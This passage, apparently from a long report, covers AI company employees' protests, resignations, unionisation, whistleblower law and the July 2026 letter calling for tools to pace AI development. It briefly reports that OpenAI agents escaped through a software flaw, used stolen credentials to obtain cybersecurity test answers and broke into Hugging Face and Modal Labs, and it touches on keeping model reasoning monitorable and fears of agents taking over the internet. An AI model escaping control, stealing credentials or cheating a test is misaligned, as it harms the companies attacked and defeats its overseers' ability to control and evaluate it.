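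One difference is that OpenAI signed its deal during a public controversy. Google never announced its deal internally, according to Turner, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Customers left ChatGPT in March, but Google faced no similar campaign in April.

Google had withdrawn from one weapons project in February, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The company seems to distinguish between building a particular weapon and selling a general model to an army. That distinction would have excluded some projects under the old principles too, but it gives little protection when the army can use the general model in its weapons work and Google cannot see what happens on a classified network.

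### Why the staff had less bargaining power

The April letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven letter. Google would probably have resisted a larger letter too, because by then it had much more to lose by refusing the Pentagon.

Suppose each resignation costs Google $1 million in recruitment and delay. Then 15 resignations would cost as much as Maven's initial contract was worth, at the upper estimate of $15 million. If the 2026 agreement was worth $200 million, the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement, matching its value would take 200 resignations. Google also had to consider what had happened to Anthropic, which said the government's retaliation might cost it billions. If Google feared losing another $1 billion, staff would have had to credibly threaten 1,200 resignations, more than the number of people who signed the letter.

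Few people who sign a protest letter resign. In 2018, about 12 of more than 4,000 signers did, roughly 0.3%, and at that rate 1,000 signatures would lead to three resignations. These figures are crude, since revenue is not profit and protests also bring bad publicity and lower morale, but they show why a letter that worked in 2018 could fail in 2026.

Rivals' decisions also made refusal harder. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so Google could argue that it was only doing what others did. An employee who left over the contract had fewer places to go, because most of the large companies likely to hire them had signed too.

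Organising inside the company had become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that Google responded to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had counted such tools among the community's main resources. Layoffs across the industry, including about 12,000 at Google in 2023, made people more cautious. Staff at other companies have also lost their jobs in disputes over what they may say, including three safety researchers at OpenAI in October 2026.

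AI has also begun to replace some of the labour that gave these employees their influence. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a project can keep running with fewer engineers. In the earlier formula for refusal, this raises *r*, the share of a refuser's output that a substitute supplies. If *r* rises from 0.9 to 0.98, it takes 50 refusals instead of ten to deprive a project of one worker's output.

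The same change may give more leverage to the few people whose judgement AI cannot yet replace. If losing one of them would cost Google $300 million, four departures would cost the $1.2 billion in the example above. Turner's strategy relied on this leverage, but in its only clear test, Dean signed the brief and Google signed the contract anyway. Dean had left Google by early August, although Pichai had tried to keep him. Nothing public ties his departure to the contract, so it cannot show what a threat to leave beforehand would have achieved.

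The scarcity of talent therefore still gives some employees power, but fewer than in 2018, and those few tend to be senior, well paid and close to management. Belfield's two conditions now mostly apply to different people, since Google could replace most of the employees who share the protesters' views without much difficulty.

### What 43 disputes have in common

To find patterns in disputes of this kind, Pi and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". The search produced 296 results, and they added cases from news reports and two earlier academic studies. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new categories. The final set had 43 cases, including British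 students' fight against an exam-grading algorithm and the Hollywood writers' strike.

One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found further evidence, and settled these together. The study identifies five factors that affected the outcomes:

1. **Whether the harm is concrete and traceable.** A wrong exam grade is easier to contest than a bias spread across thousands of job applications.
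2. **Whether challengers form a visible coalition.** Publicity raises the cost of doing nothing.
3. **What it costs the organisation to give way.** Organisations concede sooner when they have an easy alternative to the system in dispute.
4. **Whether anyone can enforce a result.** European regulators have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI repeatedly, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no European base.
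5. **How challengers define the problem.** Linking individual complaints to a pattern can lead to broader changes, and an argument about fair procedure can succeed where a technical one stalls.

Having plenty of one factor does not make up for lacking another. Traceable harm matters most at the start, and enforcement matters most after a win.

Maven and Nimbus illustrate this. Google employees ran public, well-organised campaigns against both, using similar methods, but got opposite results. Pi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the third factor, because Google had a binding contract and business interests to protect in Nimbus, while in Maven it could wait for the contract to end. They add that the Nimbus protesters warned more of future harms than immediate ones, which left room to dispute who was responsible and made the matter seem less urgent. In such cases they recommend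 gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards before demanding that a company abandon a system.

Comparing Maven and Nimbus cannot isolate a cause, because Nimbus was also far larger, had a different customer and began four years later. The 2026 Pentagon deal went ahead over staff objections, although Google was not bound by a clause like the one in Nimbus when they objected. The Nimbus clause was probably an obstacle, but removing it might not have been enough.

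The study found that many of the campaigners' wins were partial, slow or reversible, and this applies strongly to Google. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace an algorithm that had cut disabled people's care budgets, but had not finished by 2026. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but voters weakened the city's controls on surveillance in 2024. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage that begins when they win.

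This is easy to miss, even in their own coding, which lists Maven as a dispute that Google's employees won within a year, with the project abandoned and company policy reformed. That was true in 2018, but the policy reform lasted less than seven years. A list made in 2019 would have counted San Francisco's ban as an equally complete success.

The list cannot show how often challenges succeed. The researchers record that an organisation withdrew the disputed system or feature in 16 of the 43 cases, at least for a time, and that six produced only a symbolic response or none. But, as they acknowledge, they drew on disputes that reached the press, a court or a regulator, so the sample leaves out most unpublicised complaints, as well as concessions that companies made quietly. One of their sources examined systems that organisations had abandoned, which probably makes withdrawal look more common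 than it is. The study did not test whether the five factors predict success, so they are best read as a checklist for campaigners.

### Resignations and a union

Several DeepMind employees resigned over military work in 2026, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One was Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In a letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human".

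Her departure did not change the military contracts, but it may have changed her colleagues' terms of employment. She published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind is now looking to amend these clauses, including for existing staff. Such clauses had weakened employees' ability to take a dispute to the public, which Belfield thought they relied on.

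Others at DeepMind's London office want a union, which could address the weak bargaining structure that Belfield identified. In May they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, which would represent about 1,000 people (Fortune, 2026). Google declined to do so voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service (AFP, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). By November a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

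DeepMind's London staff, now about 1,200 people, will soon vote on union recognition. The organisers want employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially those that would help armies automate killing or governments conduct surveillance. They told Steinhorn that they need to organise before companies can claim that AI makes researchers replaceable too. They also believe their position is strong, because DeepMind worries about losing staff and has not laid anyone off in years. Steinhorn writes for a publication that sides with workers, and the organisers have reason to sound confident before a vote.

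Google argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. Britain's compulsory recognition procedure does cover only pay, hours and holidays, though Google could agree to discuss more. The organisers may do better by framing their demand around employees' duties, since British law protects strikes over working conditions and the allocation of work, but not strikes over a company's choice of customers.

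Even a full agreement would have limits. British collective agreements are not usually enforceable in court unless the parties say so in writing, although individual terms can become part of an employee's contract. Unlike Google's AI Principles, a right to refuse written into those contracts would bind the company, and managers could not remove it by editing a web page. It would protect the jobs of people who refuse, but it would stop a military project only if so many of them used it that Google could not find other people or machines to do the work.

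## OpenAI's staff: a threat to quit, a letter and a whistleblower law

By 2026 Google's staff had little power left to restrain their employer. OpenAI's staff once had enough to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman, within five days of the board dismissing him in November 2023. Far fewer employees later warned about OpenAI's conduct. They got the company to drop some harsh contract terms and helped to win a whistleblower law in California. But that law does not protect people who take their concerns to outside safety groups, and a dispute over three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 is mainly about contact with such groups.

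### The board's power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit's control to raise money from investors and give its staff a financial stake. It capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and reserved anything above the cap for the non-profit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

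The non-profit's directors controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive by a majority vote. Their legal duty was to the non-profit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company warned investors that this mission came before their returns. This structural lever inside a single company allowed the directors to put safety ahead of profit if the two conflicted.

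### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman, resigned the same day.

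Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the board named a new interim chief executive. A few hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 500 employees published a letter threatening to resign and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's dismissal three days before the letter.

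Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs. Altman regained his board seat the following March, as Silicon UK noted.

That month OpenAI also summarised a law firm's review of the affair. The review found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. But in May Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot tell how the review dealt with her complaint.

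### Why the board believed the threat

At Google in 2018, about one signer in 300 actually resigned. OpenAI's directors had good reason to expect a far higher proportion to quit. The letter said Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them, and Microsoft's technology chief promised to match their pay. Staying also looked likely to lose them money, because the dismissal put in doubt a deal in which employees were about to sell some of their equity at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

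The number of signatures mattered as much as the money. Suppose an employee's stake is worth $1 million if everyone stays and loses value in proportion to the share of staff who leave, while Microsoft's offer is worth $600,000. If 10% of the staff leave, the stake is still worth $900,000, and the employee does better to stay. Once more than 40% leave, moving pays better, and at 90% the stake is worth $100,000. The first 500 signatures came from about 65% of the staff. On these invented figures, anyone who believed the signatories would leave had a reason to sign too, whatever they thought of Altman.

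The threat may still have been partly a bluff, and the board gave way before it was tested. Business Insider reported a few weeks later that employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

### How a pledge defeated a safeguard

The directors had the right to choose OpenAI's chief executive. No investor could outvote them and no court ruled against them, but they could not make 700 people work for the person they chose.

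Holding firm would not have slowed the work much either, even if the directors had destroyed the company by doing so. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and if it had hired most of OpenAI's staff, it could have continued nearly all of the work without a non-profit board above it.

The staff's pledge to quit prevailed over the board's legal power because they were the company's main asset and could move together to another employer. The pledge also removed a check on a frontier developer, whereas Google's employees had tried to create one.

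Many of OpenAI's safety researchers signed, so the signatures don't show that its staff cared little about safety. The board had accused a leader they knew without explaining why, and many of them stood to lose a life-changing sum of money. Better reasons would probably have reduced the number of signatures, but the share sale and the job offer would have been just as tempting, so the board might still have lost. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit and that governments should regulate them.

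In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. Before agreeing to the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions, one of which lets a safety committee under the non-profit halt the release of a model. Employees could still threaten to quit over such a decision, but a new board could not simply drop the conditions to win them back.

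### The price of leaving

Many of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left after the crisis, and around half had gone by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Some of them found that speaking freely after leaving could cost them a lot of money.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, over several years. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who left without signing an exit agreement could lose even their vested equity. The agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from revealing that the ban existed. Leaving and then criticising the company could therefore be very expensive.

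Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He wrote that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and the *New York Times* valued that equity at $1.7 million.

Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* adds that the company set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its exit agreements had contained similar bans, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

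Kokotajlo's refusal is a rare case in which one person's private decision changed the terms for a whole workforce. Although OpenAI did not need him back, his refusal gave Piper's story a named person who had been willing to lose $1.7 million for the right to speak, which made the clause very hard to defend.

OpenAI also lost little by giving way, and the old terms may have been unlawful. That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the agency. But the new terms were OpenAI's own commitments, and rivals did not have to copy them. Google DeepMind was still using lifetime bans two years later.

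### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They therefore asked AI companies to make four promises:

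1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

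OpenAI had largely met the first request before the letter appeared. It could cite its new hotline as a partial answer to the second, and its spokeswoman agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The fourth was the hardest for any company to accept, because it would let an employee decide alone that the other channels had failed and then publish secrets. All four were requests for company commitments, not laws.

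### What California made law

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, was already promoting a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, when the letter appeared. Kokotajlo publicly supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener returned the following January with SB 53, which at first did little more than protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Lawmakers later added a requirement that developers publish safety information. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The letter probably helped the bill pass, because its signers had first-hand experience of the problem, but it was not the only cause, since Wiener's earlier bill came before it.

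SB 53 protects employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming is not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

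These employees may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the act lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

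Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If the company retaliates, they can sue, ask a court for an urgent order and recover their legal costs. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees a great deal because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its motives.

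The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates on each report to the person who made it, and brief their directors every quarter. That turns part of the letter's second request into law. But SB 53 left out the independent organisation, and it gives no new protection to people who go to the press.

A lawsuit over xAI's chatbot, Grok, may show how California courts treat employees' warnings inside an AI company. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports the engineer's claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias.

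### Europe and Congress

The European Union protects more people and sometimes lets them go public. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers may tell the public if they first reported to the authorities and got no adequate response, usually within three months, or immediately if the danger is imminent. But they must reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law, so the directive may not cover a risk that no rule forbids. The directive is also of little use to staff in San Francisco, whose employment disputes go to American courts.

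In May 2025 Republican and Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and they could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

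| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | Employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | Public authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53 | Staff at frontier developers who are responsible for safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
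| EU directive and AI Act | Anyone with a work connection, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law | The employer, public authorities and, under conditions, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, neglected dangers | Federal authorities, Congress, the employer |

None of the American measures in the table lists a private safety organisation as someone an employee may tell.

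### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) explains that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

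OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Their accounts of the three cases differ a good deal.

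Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, and he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and some new designs could make that reasoning harder to read. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

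Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs, but Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the company's infrastructure. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and deny being the source of a September news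 article about OpenAI's less monitorable designs, which they say undermined their own work.

OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Nobody outside the company knew at the time what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comments, after removing the sensitive parts. Balesni's account is very similar. Either some safety researchers keep ignoring a clear rule, or OpenAI has left the rule unclear for more than two years.

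OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because its model designs are worth a great deal to rivals and foreign governments. Disappearing messages also make it hard for a company to check what its staff have shared. But Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to pace themselves, which is bad for safety. Balesni was trying to get companies to accept a shared limit, and he could hardly have done that without talking to people outside OpenAI.

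### Whether the law would help the three

California employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, so OpenAI did not have to publish or prove its reasons. The researchers would need to show that the real reason was unlawful.

The law would probably not protect staff who contact METR or Redwood. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but that he knew of no law covering disclosures to private third parties or the press. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a protected route to an independent expert organisation, one of the requests that SB 53 left out.

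The three would have a better case if they could link their dismissals to warnings they gave inside OpenAI. SB 53 appears to cover Korbak and Balesni as safety staff, and may cover Wang, who helped lead work on the company's safety cases. Balesni says he discussed monitorability with executives and directors. If he showed that those discussions contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. But a court would first have to find that a gradual loss of monitorability is a "specific and substantial danger", which is doubtful. Wang's account fits the law less well, because it concerns an email she opened and not a warning she gave.

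The law fits the case of two other OpenAI employees better. According to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent Altman on 29 October, they told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Constantin reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. SB 53 protects employees who warn managers about a specific failing, if the danger is serious enough, but it did not make the executives act on the warning.

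The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared and with whom. The public record does not show what they shared or with whom, and it is also unclear what OpenAI's written policy said at the time. Until these facts are known, there is no good basis for calling the researchers whistleblowers or leakers.

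The researchers fear that the dismissals frightened the remaining staff, but we also can't measure how much. They had also worried that OpenAI would use the affair to limit its work with METR. OpenAI kept METR and signed an agreement with it in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the terms were narrower than Altman had promised in September.

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups. This is reasonable, because such groups owe the public nothing and may guard secrets badly. The argument is much weaker for an evaluator the company has let in, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood for six days after the break-in. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list of people staff may tell, and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for something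 simpler, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Until one of these things happens, employees who want legal protection should take their concern to a manager or a public authority before they discuss it with anyone else outside the company. The week the dismissals became public, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and the risks of its models. SB 53 would have protected safety staff who took evidence of a catastrophic danger to his office.

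## AI company employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the signers' largest employers, supported the request, which is unusual for an employee letter. The staff who protested at Google and OpenAI, by contrast, were mostly trying to change what their own employer did. By December several company heads had also called for a slowdown, but the government had done little of what the employees had asked for.

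### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Each generation of systems could then help build the next one faster than people could, a process called recursive self-improvement, and AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. If that happens, society may need to slow AI development to gain time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow them all down together. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

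The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to do not want a pause, but want to be able to have one later. The letter also did not name the tools. Governments would presumably need a way to check how much computing power a company is using to train new models, and an agreement on what would start and end a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that including such details in the letter would have been a mistake, presumably because each one would have led some people not to sign.

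A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed how its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Nolan, the two models involved escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training. Before the incident, on 4 June, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

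### Who signed

The list grew from 1,134 signatures on the first day to 1,224 the next. It had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

In the copy of the first day's list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 867 signers gave their names and 267, almost a quarter, gave only their employer. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 included staff of the newer laboratories Thinking Machines and Inherent, which SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, conspicuously missing.

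The table shows a calculation by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes, of how much of each company had signed by that evening.

| Company | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figure for Google is probably too high. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that number must cover little more than DeepMind, while some signers work elsewhere in the company. At all three companies, the great majority of employees did not sign on the first day.

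Senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee. The named signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, and several people who later left their companies in public disputes. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October, and OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang the same month. Nothing connects these departures to the letter, but they show that some signers were willing to take greater risks than signing a letter.

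### What a signature was worth

On 29 July Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. OpenAI then endorsed the letter, but said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic also endorsed it and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed.

For staff at those two companies, signing therefore meant agreeing with their employer. They gave up no pay and didn't commit to doing anything. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $1.7 million for the right to criticise OpenAI, which is much better evidence of worry than signing the letter. The letter's anonymous signers may have thought they were taking a risk, but it was far smaller than his.

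The need to suit everyone also weakened the wording. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to more capable AI, objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. He would have preferred a plain statement that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz shares some of these objections but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Both are probably right. The letter shows that people across the industry want a way to slow down, but not how dangerous each of them thinks AI is.

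OpenAI's support for another letter that month also raises doubts. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published a letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Willison reports that 235 companies backed it and that OpenAI signed later. Opposing these restrictions is hard to reconcile with supporting a way to slow down, because governments could persuade a few companies to train more slowly but could not recall a powerful model that thousands of people had already copied.

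A letter can help with a collective action problem even if signing it demands little. The signers could not have solved theirs by slowing down on their own, so it was reasonable to ask for a rule instead of making a sacrifice. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement creates "common knowledge", meaning that people at each company know that people at the others are worried too, and know that the others know it. A joint letter might therefore change what rivals expect of one another, which can matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would still do less than a visible slowdown by one of the firms.

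### Two earlier letters

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pledge against autonomous weapons, had also organised two well-known public statements about the most capable AI.

| Date | Request | Who signed | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | All laboratories should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, few of them leaders of the companies concerned | No laboratory paused |
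| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including leading scientists and public figures from left and right | No ban |
| July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow automated AI development | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | Calls for a slowdown from company heads, and no international system |

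The first two letters had far more signers, but most of those signers could not do what the letters asked. Elon Musk, an exception, announced his own AI company four months after signing the 2023 letter. The July letter's signers build the technology, but they asked for much less.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was no good use for the extra time. Models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but governments could have spent those three years developing the tools that Amodei and his colleagues said in 2026 did not exist.

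### The company heads call for a slowdown

Amodei published that essay on 12 September and took its title from the letter. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he thought a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Altman's support on the same day. Musk and Demis Hassabis also agreed publicly.

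Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, while training continued.

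The letter probably influenced the timing and language of the essay, but it is hard to say that it changed Amodei's mind. He had signed it, and the events he cites as reasons would have worried him anyway.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he hosted the signing of the voluntary White House Accord, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which fell short of what the employees had requested. The closest the government came to their request was an agreement with China, during a state visit in September, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident but would not slow AI development.

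Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about how much is needed. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation to govern its pace. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that reducing the risks that much would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

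The main question is how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. American companies might be able to slow down without China's agreement if an extra year or two is enough, as Amodei's first essay suggests, but not if it takes ten. Neither estimate can be proved, but Amodei's plan works only if the shorter one is correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

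### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to compete less, so customers will get worse products for their money. They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

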